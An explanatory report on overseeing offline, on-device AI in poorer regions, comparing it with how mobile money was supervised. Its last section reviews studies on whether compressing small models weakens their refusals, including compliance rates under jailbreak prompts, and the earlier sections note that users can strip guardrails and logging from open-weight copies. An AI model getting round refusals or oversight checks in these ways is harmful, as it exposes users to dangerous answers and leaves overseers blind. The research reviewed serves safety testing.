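# Safety oversight of on-device AI in low-income, low-connectivity regions

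## AI that runs without a connection, and what its overseers lose

On-device AI runs on the user's own phone, tablet or local computer. The chatbots most people know send each question over the internet to a data centre, where a large model computes the reply. Because an on-device model computes its replies locally, it keeps working in a village with no signal or after the month's data has run out. Many governments, charities and companies expect AI to reach poorer regions partly in this form.

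Safety oversight covers testing a model before release, controlling how it spreads, updating it, watching for harm, responding to misuse and settling who is liable when something goes wrong. Much of this work, as companies now do it for cloud services, depends on a connection that an on-device model runs without.

### How a model fits on a phone

A language model is stored as a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set through training. If a developer publishes the file so that anyone can download, run and alter it, the model is open-weight. Many on-device models are open-weight, but a company can also put a closed model inside its phone app, and open-weight models can run in data centres. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data, for example to add a language. It costs far less than training a model from scratch, so small firms can do it.

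To run a model at a usable speed, a device has to hold the weights in memory, and a simple sum gives the space they need:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each, and quantization stores them with fewer. At 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 different values, so the software groups the weights into small blocks and keeps a scaling factor for each block to limit the rounding error.

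| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.13 GB | 0.07 GB | 0.03 GB |
| 1 billion | 2 GB | 1 GB | 0.5 GB |
| 4 billion | 8 GB | 4 GB | 2 GB |
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB |

Real files are slightly larger because they include the scaling factors. The model also needs working memory, mainly for a record of the conversation, which grows as the conversation gets longer.

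The cheapest Android phones commonly have 2 to 4 GB of memory, and the operating system and open apps use much of it. A 1-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits per parameter should fit on many of these phones, though with little room to spare. A 4-billion-parameter model at the same precision will not fit on a 2 GB phone, and on a 4 GB phone it would leave almost no memory for anything else. So the models that poorer users can run on their own phones are very small by current standards and heavily compressed, and heavy compression can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

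### What a cloud provider can do, and what is left offline

A provider's control over a model in the cloud depends on every request passing through its servers. The provider can see what people ask and filter requests or answers for harmful content, often with a separate and usually smaller model called a guardrail model. If engineers discover that the model gives a dangerous dose for a child's medicine, they can patch it on the servers, and every user has the correction at the next request. The provider can also suspend the account of someone who uses the service to write scam messages, and it can keep logs so that an investigator can find out after an accident what answer the patient received.

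When a phone runs the model offline, the provider loses three of these powers entirely. Requests never leave the device, so the provider cannot see them. There is no account to suspend, because the model runs for anyone who has the file. There is also no central log. An app may save a record on the phone, but someone has to go and collect it.

Developers can still filter and patch models that run offline, but less effectively. They can ship a guardrail model inside the same app, although it takes up scarce memory, and users of an open-weight model can load the weights into other software without the guardrail. Developers can also publish a corrected version, but old copies keep running until their owners replace them, and nobody has a list of owners for a file that people copy from phone to phone.

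These losses occur because the model runs on the device, and a good connection does not by itself reverse them. Even when a phone is on fast office wifi, the model's maker cannot see requests to a local model unless the app includes code that reports them. Regulators lose the same powers indirectly, because they would normally exercise them by giving orders to the provider.

Some of this loss is intended. A woman who asks her phone about contraception may have good reasons not to want a record on a foreign company's server or her own government's. UNDP's *Why the future of AI is also local* (2026) counts it as an advantage that local processing reduces the raw data leaving a device or facility. But she is also less protected against a wrong answer. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) points out that fluent but unsupported output is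 most dangerous offline, where the user cannot check it against anything else.

### Five degrees of disconnection

"Offline" covers very different situations. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis sort connectivity into five regimes, from C0, always connected to the cloud, to C4, physically cut off from outside networks. No standards body has adopted their proposed scale, but it is useful here because it links each regime to the ways an update can arrive. The table adds a typical user for each regime.

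| Regime | Connection | Where the model runs | Typical user | When the maker can reach the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Constant broadband | In the cloud, or partly so | An office worker with a chatbot | At any time |
| C1 | Cloud within reach, but delay, privacy or cost favours local work | On the device, with the cloud as fallback | A city phone with costly data | Often, when the app synchronises or turns to the cloud |
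| C2 | Offline for long spells, with periodic synchronisation | On the device | A village phone that is online weekly | During the weekly connection |
| C3 | No routine two-way connection | On the device | A clinic computer that staff update by memory card | When someone carries a file in |
| C4 | No physical link to outside networks | On the device, with everything loaded beforehand | A sealed laboratory or government machine | Only through controlled transfer by hand |

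C0 and C1 may have the same connection and differ only in where the model runs. The clinic computer belongs at C3 if it only lacks a usable connection, and at C4 if its owners keep it physically disconnected and control every transfer.

The scale is hard to apply to poor regions, as that border shows. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis had ships, remote infrastructure, disaster response, factories and defence sites in mind, where the people who keep a machine offline usually have procedures for what goes into it. A rural clinic is offline because nobody has built the line or paid the bill, and its memory card may have come from the district office or from a relative's laptop. The clinic is then as isolated as a C3 system but lacks the controlled channel that makes C3 tolerable.

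A phone's place on the scale can also change. The same handset may be at C1 in town and at C2 in the village, so a rule that assigned each device to a regime when it was sold would be wrong for many of them within a month.

Shared machines can run larger models than phones can. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, without a network connection. The software searched a local collection of documents, and the model answered from the passages it found. The 3-billion-parameter model's replies contained the right answer as often as the 7-billion model's (75%), with less than half the delay and estimated energy use. The larger model's answers matched the reference answers more closely, though, and carried less risk of error. Still, a clinic could run this kind of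 document assistant today on a small, cheap computer.

### What developers have released

The best documented recent release for an African language is Swahili Gemma 1B. Google DeepMind's *Swahili Gemma 1B from Crane AI Labs bridges the gap* describes how Crane AI Labs, a start-up building offline models for Sub-Saharan Africa, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a 1-billion-parameter open-weight model from Google, on synthetic text and corrections from local language experts. The team used QLoRA, which keeps the original model compressed and trains only a small set of added parameters. It then converted the fine-tuned model for its phone app, TANO, and released a separate version for ordinary computers at 4 and 8 bits, or about 0.5 and 1 GB by the calculation above. A model for Luganda, a Ugandan language, has followed.

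The small model reached 94% of the performance of Gemma 3 27B, a model 27 times its size, on English-to-Swahili translation. This is an impressive result, but for a narrow skill. It is based on two scores, BLEU and chrF++, which measure how far a translation overlaps with a reference translation. They don't measure whether the model gives sound advice about malaria in Swahili. Google DeepMind lists partners, including the telecoms company MTN, Ugandan banks and Ugandan ministries, and beta testers, including teachers, health workers and farmers, but it gives no number of users. It also has a stake in how the project is seen, because it made the underlying model.

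The release also shows how quickly responsibility is divided. Google trained the base model, and Crane AI Labs modified it. Anyone with a laptop can now run the computer version in free software that neither company controls, and neither will see any of the requests.

In September 2026, Tether, best known for its dollar-pegged cryptocurrency, released open translation models for 19 African languages. They run entirely on phones and laptops, according to *Tether Releases Open Offline Translation Models for 19 African Languages* (Whitehead, 2026). In October, VoxNexus' press release *Speaks Your Language, No Internet Needed* announced a voice system that recognises speech in 36 languages, translates 103 and speaks 45, including Swahili, Hausa and Yorùbá. Its smallest speech recognition model has 65 million parameters, small enough for nearly any smartphone, and VoxNexus claims fewer word errors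 than open-source models almost ten times larger. The live demonstration it publicised, in Spanish and English at the Madrid launch of a new flagship MediaTek chip, was an easier test than Hausa on a $90 phone in a noisy market would be.

These release-day announcements establish only that the products exist. Offline AI is older than the present wave. UNDP cites PlantVillage Nuru, a phone tool that diagnoses crop disease in the field without internet access, which researchers described in 2020. But UNDP too offers the tool as an example of design and does not say how many farmers use it. GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, makes the case for local AI in *Looking beyond the cloud* but concedes that evidence on its feasibility and economics in resource-constrained settings is still limited.

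### Will AI arrive this way?

There are good reasons to run AI on phones rather than in the cloud. GSMA notes that Africa has 18% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data centre capacity, that local firms pay for foreign cloud services in dollars while their own currencies fluctuate, and that power cuts and slow connections make real-time use unreliable. Smartphones made up 51% of Africa's mobile connections in 2023, and GSMA expects 81% by 2030. Rural users have the most to gain, since UNDP cites 2024 figures showing 83% of urban people online but only 48% of rural people. Once a model is on the phone, each answer costs its developer almost nothing, and Kato Steven Mubiru, a co-founder of Crane AI Labs, suggests that this may be the only sustainable way to offer a free consumer app in Africa.

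GSMA's other figures suggest that a missing signal is rarely what keeps people offline. In November 2026 GSMA's *Africa’s Digital Progress Accelerates, but 64% Usage Gap Shows Next Challenge* put mobile broadband coverage at 92% of Africa's population and use of mobile internet on one's own device at 28%. Nearly two thirds of Africans therefore live within reach of a network but do not use it. The main obstacle across the low- and middle-income countries that GSMA surveyed is the price of the handset. At the end of 2025 an entry-level internet phone cost the poorest fifth of people in such countries 44% of an average month's income, and 76% in Sub-Saharan Africa. Among people who are already online, the cost of data and devices significantly limits further use, according to GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025). Only 24% of Africans owned a smartphone in 2024, according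 to TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*. (That figure counts people, whereas the 51% above counts connections, and one person may hold several.) Women are at a disadvantage compared with men, and Malinga (2026), in *Smartphone gap keeps African women offline*, reports that 34% of women in Sub-Saharan Africa own a smartphone.

On-device AI may be hard to adopt in low-income regions because, although it uses less data, it needs a better phone, and the phone is what people cannot afford.

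Running a model locally may also save less data than it seems to. *Edge-Native LLMs* (Tetteh, 2026) models a rural school with 50 tablets, where each learner has 20 spoken tutoring sessions a day of 25 seconds each. At 8 kilobytes a second for upload and download combined, those 25,000 seconds of audio, plus text, use about 205 MB a day for the whole school, or roughly 4 MB per learner. Downloading a 0.5 GB model over the same network would use as much data as about 120 days of one learner's cloud tutoring, and typed questions would use far less data than speech. Data costs favour the local model when people use it heavily for a long time, when one download serves many users, or when the file arrives on a memory card.

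The market for cheap phones is shrinking. O'Grady's *Why are smartphone sales declining in Africa?* reports that in August 2026 the research firm Omdia forecast a 26% fall in Africa's smartphone market for the year and found that makers could no longer profitably build a $75 phone. Third-quarter shipments to Africa fell 40% from a year earlier, to 13.7 million, and Telecompaper's *African smartphone shipments plunge 40% in Q3* gives Omdia's forecast of a further 25% drop in 2027. Using the same data, *暴跌40%！全球最惨手机市场诞生* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that shipments of phones under $100 fell by nearly 70%, while sales of feature phones, the basic handsets that cannot run a language model, rose 27%.

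IDC, another research firm, also expects a decline worldwide. In December 2026 it forecast that about 180 million phones under $200 would ship in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) reports that IDC's previous forecast for 2027 was 285 million. The cause is the price of memory, the component a local model needs most. Building cloud AI is raising that price, which makes the hardware for offline AI more expensive. Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now account for about half of available memory capacity, according to Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026), and IDC doesn't expect relief until the second half of 2028.

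Shipment figures cover only new phones, not those already in use. In Kenya, where shipments fell 16% in the first quarter of 2026, buyers responded to higher prices by keeping their handsets longer, according to TelecomLead's *Africa Smartphone Market Grows 3% in Q1 2026*. The phones in use there are therefore likely to be older, with little memory to spare. Such phones can still run a 65-million-parameter speech model but are poorly suited to a 4-billion-parameter assistant.

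Cloud chatbots can reach users much more easily than offline models can. The heavy computation happens on remote servers, so an old phone with a browser or a messaging app is enough. GSMA counts 4.8 billion people who already use mobile internet on their own device, which is an upper limit on the possible audience rather than a measure of chatbot use. A developer of offline models must first persuade each user to make room for a large file.

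This evidence suggests that most poor users are unlikely to carry a general assistant that never connects to a server in the next few years. It seems more likely that they will use small speech and translation models on ordinary phones, larger models on shared machines in clinics and schools, and many systems that mix local and cloud computation. UNDP also expects a mixture. If that is right, institutions will be responsible for many of the more capable offline models, so overseers will at least have someone to contact. This would not help them oversee the small open models that individuals pass between phones.

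### Systems that use the cloud when they can

A hybrid system runs a small model on or near the device and keeps a connection to a larger system. Usually, the local model handles routine requests, and the app sends harder ones to the cloud if there is a signal. In Tetteh's proposed tutor, the model instead runs on a telecom operator's computing equipment close to the school, so lessons continue when the wider internet fails. The system exchanges curriculum changes, teacher feedback and audit records with the centre whenever a link is available. Tetteh estimates that this exchange would use 2 to 20 MB a day, compared with 205 MB for the cloud version. These figures are modelled and have not yet been tested in a school.

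Synchronisation is the most important moment for oversight. A village phone that connects on market day can download a corrected model and, if its owner has agreed, upload a summary of the week's errors. This restores some of the overseers' ability to patch models and read logs, but with a delay of days that cloud systems don't have, and overseers still cannot stop a harmful answer as it happens.

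The records that do come back are also not a fair sample. Under the usual design, the provider sees only the questions that the small model sent on to the provider, from users who had a signal at the time. Overseers most need to know when the local model confidently gave a wrong answer to someone who was offline all week, but those cases are the least likely to appear in the records.

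## How mobile money was supervised through licensed providers

Regulators in low-income regions have already supervised mobile money, a digital service that runs on cheap phones. It lets people without a bank account store money, send it to another phone and withdraw it as cash at a local shop. *The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026* (Storchi, 2026) counts 2.3 billion registered accounts worldwide in 2025, 593 million of them active in a given month. Transactions totaled $2.1 trillion, about two thirds of it in Sub-Saharan Africa.

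Governments oversee mobile money mainly through licensed intermediaries, firms that a regulator authorises and holds responsible for the service, including for the agents who deliver it. This seems an obvious model for offline AI because it reached the same villages with few inspectors, though whether it would work for AI depends on why it worked for mobile money.

### One transfer, from cash to cash

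Suppose Achieng, who works in Nairobi, wants to send 1,000 shillings to her father in a distant village. Both own basic phones and have accounts with the same provider. Achieng opened hers by taking her identity card to an agent, typically a shopkeeper, who registered her SIM card and linked the account to her phone number.

*Regulating Mobile Money* (Greenacre, 2018) describes the common model, in which the agent holds a stock of electronic money, known as float. He bought it earlier with his own cash, which is now in a bank account on behalf of customers. When Achieng gives him 1,000 shillings in notes, he keeps the notes and moves 1,000 shillings of float to her account. She then opens a simple menu on her phone and enters her father's number, the amount and her PIN. The provider's computers subtract the sum from her balance and add it to her father's. Her father goes to an agent in the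 village, transfers the 1,000 shillings to that agent's account and takes the same amount in notes.

If each agent starts with 5,000 shillings of float, and leaving fees aside, the provider's ledger changes like this:

| Step | City agent | Achieng | Her father | Village agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Achieng pays in cash | 4,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
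| Achieng sends the money | 4,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Her father withdraws cash | 4,000 | 0 | 0 | 6,000 | 10,000 |

The bank account should hold 10,000 shillings throughout, so a regulator can check whether all the customers' money is there by comparing the ledger's total with the bank balance.

Achieng's phone only sends instructions over the mobile network and shows the result; it does none of this accounting. A very simple phone is therefore enough, but she cannot pay anyone without a signal.

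The ledger records both phone numbers, the amount and the date of every transfer, according to *What are AML/CFT risks of mobile money services* (Cizmaziova, 2025), a briefing for the U4 Anti-Corruption Resource Centre. The central bank requires the provider to monitor Achieng's payment instead of doing so itself. The provider's agent can refuse to open an account for someone without identity papers. Its software can reject a transfer above a set limit, flag an unusual pattern or freeze an account before anyone withdraws the cash. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, sets international standards that also require the provider to report suspicious transactions to the authorities and keep its records for at least five years.

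The ledger shows which account sent the money but not who was using the phone, which several people may share in poor rural communities. Some agents make transfers over the counter for customers who have no account, occasionally without checking their identity. The ledger also covers only part of people's economic activity. Greenacre cites surveys in which about three quarters of Kenyan adults used mobile money, but electronic payments made up only 3% of the value of all their transactions.

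### Kenya allowed first and regulated later

When the phone company Safaricom launched M-Pesa in Kenya in 2007, the central bank gave it a letter of no objection, which allowed the service to start without a full set of rules. Uganda, Tanzania, Fiji and several other countries later did the same. In 2014 Kenya replaced the letter with the National Payment System Regulations, whose 60 provisions cover capital, governance, reporting and other duties.

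The risk from seven years of light supervision was limited because a single known firm ran the service, recorded every payment, and had good reason to cooperate with the central bank. A government that let an offline model spread while it worked out the rules might have no comparable record of use and no single known firm to supervise.

The most pressing danger was that a phone company might spend its customers' money or go bankrupt and lose it. Kenya addressed this with a trust, a legal arrangement in which one party holds property for the benefit of others, so that the phone company's creditors cannot claim it. The M-Pesa Holding Company, a separate firm from the phone company Safaricom, keeps the money in a trust account at a commercial bank, and the central bank has the power to monitor that account. The separation is incomplete, since Greenacre notes that authorised Safaricom staff are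 signatories of the account.

The bank holding the pooled money could also fail. Deposit insurance normally covers each account only up to a ceiling, and the pooled money of millions of customers far exceeds it. In 2016 Nigeria extended its insurance to cover each customer's share of the pool separately, which is possible only because the ledger records those shares. Even so, a representative of Nigeria's deposit insurer publicly doubted that it had the resources to make the scheme effective.

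### Identity checks, agents and complaints

Regulators also had to require enough proof of identity to keep criminals from moving money anonymously, without shutting out the many intended users who lacked full papers. Many countries settled on tiered accounts, which let a customer with little documentation start with low limits on balances and transfers but require more proof to raise them. Several African countries accept a voter card or a letter from a local official for a basic account.

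The limits cap the damage that a poorly identified customer can do. Criminals can get round them by splitting a large sum among many small accounts, so the provider's software has to add up activity across accounts to detect this. SIM registration helps by tying each phone number to a named person, and some countries rely on it when they simplify the checks for mobile money.

Identity checks that are too strict can keep people from opening mobile money accounts. Pakistan required agents to photograph each applicant and their identity card and to verify the details with bank officials. Few agents had the money or equipment to do this. Cizmaziova cites research from 2013 showing that customers instead made 87% of the country's mobile money transactions over the counter, which required only an identity card and cash.

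No central bank could inspect every mobile money agent. Storchi counts 30 million registered agents worldwide in 2025, 11 million of them active each month. Under the FATF standards, the provider must keep a list of its agents, train them and monitor them, and it remains legally responsible for what they do in its name. This lets the regulator supervise a few firms, each of which has a reason to supervise its own agents. In a 2015 industry survey, most providers said they monitored staff, agents and customers, partly through site visits and sometimes with mystery shoppers, who pose as customers.

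This division of labour is clever but imperfect. Providers pay agents a commission on transactions, so an agent who turns away a suspicious customer loses income. Heavy requirements can also make agents' work unprofitable in remote places, where people have the fewest alternatives.

Nearly a quarter of mobile money account owners in Sub-Saharan Africa have sent money to the wrong person by mistake, and about half of them got it back. An M-Pesa customer can dial a short code to request a reversal, and the provider may freeze the recipient's account while it investigates. The provider can undo the transfer because the money is still an entry in its ledger, but it can do much less if the recipient has already withdrawn the cash.

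### Nigeria kept phone companies out

Nigeria's central bank wrote rules for mobile money at the start. Ezechukwu (2021) explains in *Regulating Innovation for Financial Inclusion* that the bank's 2009 framework and later guidelines allowed banks and other licensed firms to run mobile money services but barred phone companies from leading them. Phone companies were mostly limited to providing the network that carried the messages. The central bank argued that they had no experience of financial regulation and could endanger the stability of the financial system.

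By 2014 the central bank had issued 21 licences, but many of the non-bank licensees could not afford to build the necessary systems and agent networks. The results were much worse than Kenya's.

| | Kenya | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| First approach | Letter of no objection, 2007 | Licensing framework, 2009 |
| Who could lead a service | A phone company | Banks and licensed non-banks, but not phone companies |
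| Early adoption | 72.9% of adults had an account (World Bank data published in 2018) | 1.3% of people had ever registered for or used a service (2016 survey) |
| Account ownership in 2025 | 97% of men, 96% of women | 61% of men, 46% of women |

The early figures come from different surveys and do not measure exactly the same thing, but these differences are far too small to explain the gap. The 2025 figures come from one GSMA survey that Storchi reports.

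Nigeria's later growth suggests that its earlier rules had partly held mobile money back. In 2015 the central bank created a licence that let phone companies share their agent networks with mobile money operators. Further reforms made it easier to license agents and brought in more non-bank firms. Registered agents rose from 83,500 in 2018 to 1.3 million in 2022. Account ownership among women rose by 21 percentage points between 2024 and 2025.

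The comparison does not prove that a permissive start causes success. Kenya had a phone company that people already knew, and Ezechukwu suggests that Nigeria's non-bank services struggled partly because they lacked trusted brands and large agent networks. But they lacked these partly because the rules excluded the companies that had both.

Nigerians without a good mobile money service mostly kept using cash, because an unlicensed firm could not easily run a payment network in secret. But if a government made a similar mistake with offline AI by allowing only a few approved institutions to distribute models, and those models were poor or hard to get, people could copy an unapproved one from a friend.

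### Regulating what a service does

Kenya and Nigeria disagreed about which type of firm should be in charge. Greenacre argues that regulators should instead begin with what the service does, an idea he calls the functional approach. The regulator identifies, in order, the service's functions, the risks that come with them, the tools that could reduce those risks, and the costs of each tool, given the country's goals and enforcement resources.

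Mobile money providers keep customers' funds safe, transfer them and convert them back into cash on demand. Banks do this too, but they also lend out their depositors' money, and much of banking regulation exists because those loans may go bad or take years to repay. Most mobile money providers do not lend out customers' funds, so applying all of banking law to them would impose rules for a risk they do not create.

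If a provider fails, customers may still lose some of their money or wait a long time to get it back. A trust addresses the loss but not the delay, so Kenya gave its central bank the power to take over a failed service and have the money paid out quickly. But many customers have no bank account and would have to be paid in cash, which would undo some of the country's progress in moving people to electronic payments. Greenacre suggests transferring their balances to another provider instead, though he concedes that this may not work where one company dominates the market.

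The same reasoning could apply to offline AI. A system that recommends a dose of medicine carries much the same risk to the patient whether a ministry, a charity or a phone maker supplied it, so the supplier's duties should depend on the task rather than on the type of supplier. This is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which will respond to almost any request, than to a mobile money account, which can do only what its software allows. The functional approach therefore suits a crop disease tool or a clinic's document assistant much better than a general chatbot.

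### Failures despite the ledger

Fraud is common even though every transfer leaves a record. A 2024 GSMA study, cited by Storchi, rated how widespread each type of fraud is: 90% for identity fraud, 88% for schemes that trick customers into cooperating, 87% for insider fraud and 79% for SIM-swap fraud. These percentages are not shares of transactions. In a SIM swap, a criminal gets the phone company to move the victim's number to a new SIM card, then uses it to get into the account. More than a quarter of the providers in GSMA's 2025 survey said that fraud by consumers and agents did the most financial harm to customers.

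Insiders can use the ledger itself to steal. In Uganda in 2013, staff and agents of a phone company stole about $850,000 in seven transactions and passed it through 138 accounts before withdrawing it, according to Cizmaziova. Good records make such thefts easier to trace, but they did not prevent this one. Regulators have also lost track of agents' equipment. In August 2025, Nigeria's central bank gave the industry 60 days to tag every payment terminal with its location, partly to stop the use of cloned and "ghost" terminals.

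The identity rules have kept some people out. In Uganda, 79% of adults without identity papers reported difficulty buying a SIM card. Elsewhere, a preference for cash can matter more than missing papers. Among Nigerians who knew about mobile money but had no account, more than 60% of both men and women preferred cash, while 12% of men and 16% of women said they lacked the necessary documents. Women in low- and middle-income countries also remain less likely than men to own an account, and the gap grew from 30% in 2021 to 36% in 2024.

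Protection against insolvency remains largely untested. Martinez, Paterson and Greenacre (2023) point out in *Insolvency of Mobile Money Firms in Developing Countries* that most countries have no specific law covering the failure of a mobile money firm. Without an effective safeguard, customers would probably count as unsecured creditors, who share whatever is left after others have been paid. Even secured creditors, who are paid before them, recover on average only about 20 cents on the dollar in Sub-Saharan Africa. The process is also slow, with a corporate bankruptcy in Kenya typically taking four and a half years, according to Greenacre.

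Martinez and colleagues knew of no mobile money firm in a developing country that had become insolvent, so nobody knows how well Kenya's fast payout would work. A British case gives some reason for concern. When the electronic money firm Ipagoo failed in 2019, it took two years of litigation to settle how to distribute its customers' funds, even though Britain has experienced courts and detailed rules for protecting those funds.

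M-Pesa's success created another risk by making Kenya depend heavily on one company. By 2014, M-Pesa handled about two thirds of the country's national payments by volume, though that figure is now old. A single large ledger is convenient for a supervisor, but a serious failure in it could disrupt the whole economy.

Governments have also monitored mobile money for purposes other than safety. Cizmaziova cites research showing that some monitor the platforms more to track operators' revenue for tax than to prevent crime. Ghana taxed electronic transfers at 1.5% from May 2022, and surveys found people using mobile money less or splitting their payments to avoid the tax. The government later cut the rate to 1% and abolished the tax in April 2025. Experiences like this may be why some people prefer an AI model that keeps no central record.

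### Which tools would work for offline AI

Mobile money needs a ledger to work, because Achieng's balance is worth something only if the provider's records show that she has it and has not already spent it. Providers kept the ledger to run the service, not for oversight. Customers therefore connected to it for their own reasons, and regulators could build on a record that already existed.

Offline AI has no equivalent of the mobile money ledger, because a model's advice about a sick goat, for example, is just as useful if nobody records it. A developer could add a log or require regular connections, but users would gain little from either, and those with an open-weight model could avoid both. Transaction monitoring, freezes and reversals therefore don't work on a model that runs offline. The ledger can still help against scams written with an offline model, since scammers often need to move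 the proceeds through mobile money.

A regulator can set tiered duties without a ledger if the tiers depend on facts known before release. It could require little for a translation tool, much more for a system that advises on medicines, and more still if a ministry plans to install that system in a thousand clinics. These tiers would be weaker than those in mobile money, where the software rejects any transfer above the limit. By contrast, if a developer registers a general model as a translator, its users can still ask it about medicines.

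A company or ministry can also be responsible for the people who install and explain its models, even if it never sees users' questions. It needs a list of those people, a contract with them and a way to check their work, such as site visits or mystery shoppers with a set of test questions. Without a ledger, though, it would know less about what happens between visits. And when one farmer copies a model to another farmer's phone, the first farmer isn't acting as anyone's agent, so no company or ministry would be liable on this basis.

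| Tool | What it relied on in mobile money | Does an offline model meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive start, with rules later | A known firm that kept full records and needed the regulator's goodwill | Only for projects run by an identifiable deployer, and usually without full records |
| Customer funds in trust | A pool of money and a record of each customer's share | No; there is no pool of money to protect |
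| Usage limits for poorly identified customers | A ledger that adds up transactions and rejects those above the limit | No |
| Duties that rise with risk | A way to rank services by risk before harm occurs | Yes for specific tasks; harder for general assistants |
| SIM registration | A service that works only through a phone number | No; the model runs without a SIM card |
| Monitoring and account freezes | Every transaction passing through the provider | No, except for the part of a hybrid system that uses the cloud |
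| Provider liability for agents | An identifiable firm, contracts with agents and some means of checking them | Yes where a deployer uses staff or sellers; no for copies passed between individuals |
| Site visits and mystery shoppers | Access to the places where people get the service | Yes for clinics, schools and shops; rarely for private phones |
| Complaints | A provider that customers can identify and contact | Yes where there is a deployer, though it may have no record of the answer |
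| Reversals | A ledger entry that the provider can undo | No; the user may already have acted on the answer |

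## Safety tests before release: small models, compression and local languages

Developers can test a model before release without any connection to users, because they still control every copy. This testing matters more for an offline model than for a cloud service. Suppose an assistant gives a dangerous answer to one question in every thousand, and 10,000 people each ask it five questions a day. Together they receive 50 dangerous answers a day. If a cloud provider takes two days to notice and patch the fault, the total is 100. If the assistant runs offline and people keep using the faulty copy for three months, the total is about 4,500, and it would keep growing if nobody noticed the fault.

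### The tested model is often not the one that ships

A model usually changes several times between the laboratory and the phone. Google could test Gemma 3 1B only in the form it released. Crane AI Labs then changed the model for its Swahili app, and any of those changes could have altered how it responds to a harmful request. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, notes that third parties often make compressed copies with a single command. These third parties usually check only whether the copy is still capable, and assume that it still refuses what the original refused.

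Safety also depends on the app around the model. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a system that screens each request, looks up relevant documents and then decides whether to show the model's reply. In one experiment, the researchers kept every check but withheld the documents from the final one. The share of correct decisions about whether to show a reply fell from 96.0% to 69.5%. One app could therefore be much less safe than another with the same model and the same checks.

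The phone itself seems to matter less. Shekar, Krishnan and Jain (2026), in *Nexus*, ran the same compressed model file on an 8 GB phone and on a server, and 171 of 180 test questions had the same pass-or-fail result on both. The questions covered knowledge, mathematics and programming rather than harmful requests, so the result is only indirect evidence about refusals. Still, it suggests that a tester who has the exact file can do most of the testing on an ordinary server.

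### Does compression weaken refusals?

Researchers disagree about whether compression weakens a model's refusals, partly because some of their tests are very small. In *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave small models ten harmful requests each, at full precision and again at 4 bits. Most refusals persisted at 4 bits. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all ten requests both times, while refusals rose from nine to ten for IBM's Granite-4.1-3B and fell from nine to eight for Google's Gemma-2-2B. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini refused only two at full precision and three at 4 bits.

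Huang and colleagues treat Phi's weak result as evidence that compression does damage, but Phi was just as weak before they compressed it. Their sixth model, Llama-3.2-3B, can't show whether compression does damage, because its name and memory use suggest that they ran a 4-bit file in both the "before" and "after" tests.

Ten requests are enough to detect a model as weak as Phi, but too few to show that another model is safe. A model that complied with a quarter of all harmful requests would still refuse ten in a row about 6% of the time. A difference of one refusal between two runs is not evidence of a difference in safety.

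*Jagged Robustness* (2026) reports a clearer decline. Qwen3-4B complied with 35.9% of 426 harmful requests at full precision and 44.1% at 4 bits. Chance would not often produce an eight-point gap with that many requests. But this result is for one model, and an automatic grader scored its replies.

Kaya's experiment is the most informative of these, because he chose his main tests before collecting the data and used hundreds of requests for each of three models. In a stress test designed to make refusing harder, 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B complied with 24.2% of 562 harmful requests, against 18.0% for the original. Llama-3.2-3B showed no change in this test. On 400 jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals, Llama's compliance fell from 45.0% to 34.8% after compression. But the compressed Llama also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style, so its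 judgement had not really improved. A version of Qwen3-4B, the model that did worse in *Jagged Robustness*, showed no clear change in either test.

| Work | Models compared | Harmful requests per model | Result at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Five, from 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters | 10 | No model gained or lost more than one refusal |
| *Jagged Robustness* | Qwen3-4B | 426 | Compliance rose by 8 points |
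| Kaya | Three, from 3 to 4 billion parameters | 562 and 400 | One model complied more, one complied less and one showed no clear change |

To find out why the direction varies, Kaya also made copies of the models in which he changed the weights by the same overall amount as rounding does, but in a shuffled or random pattern. On average, these copies behaved almost like the originals. When he applied the real rounding errors in reverse, the change in behaviour reversed too. So the effect comes from the specific rounding errors in each file, and a tester can't predict it from the number of bits.

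A model's general quality after compression also doesn't predict whether its refusals have changed. The compressed format that most damaged the models' ability to predict ordinary text left Qwen's refusals in the stress test almost unchanged. A popular 4-bit format called Q4_K_M didn't shift refusals in either Qwen2.5-3B or Llama. Kaya cites an earlier audit in which Q4_K_M never changed refusals by more than 3 points, while other formats changed them by up to 57. Q4_K_M is therefore a sensible default, but using it doesn't replace testing.

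One request that the original model refuses and the compressed model answers is not enough to show that compression made the model less safe. Even at 8 bits, where the compressed models were nearly identical to the originals, the grader's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of requests. The changes went in both directions, and the overall rate stayed about the same.

Each compressed model file needs its own comparison with the original, because the evidence on compression is mixed. *MOMAT* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) says that quantization leaves models highly vulnerable to jailbreaks. Kaya's results do not support so general a claim, and *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier research in which compression sometimes strengthened refusals.

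### Harmful requests in seven African languages

Compression changed refusal rates by several points in these experiments, but changing the language can change them much more. The most detailed evidence comes from *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested models in seven languages with more than 10 million speakers each: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili, Yorùbá and isiXhosa.

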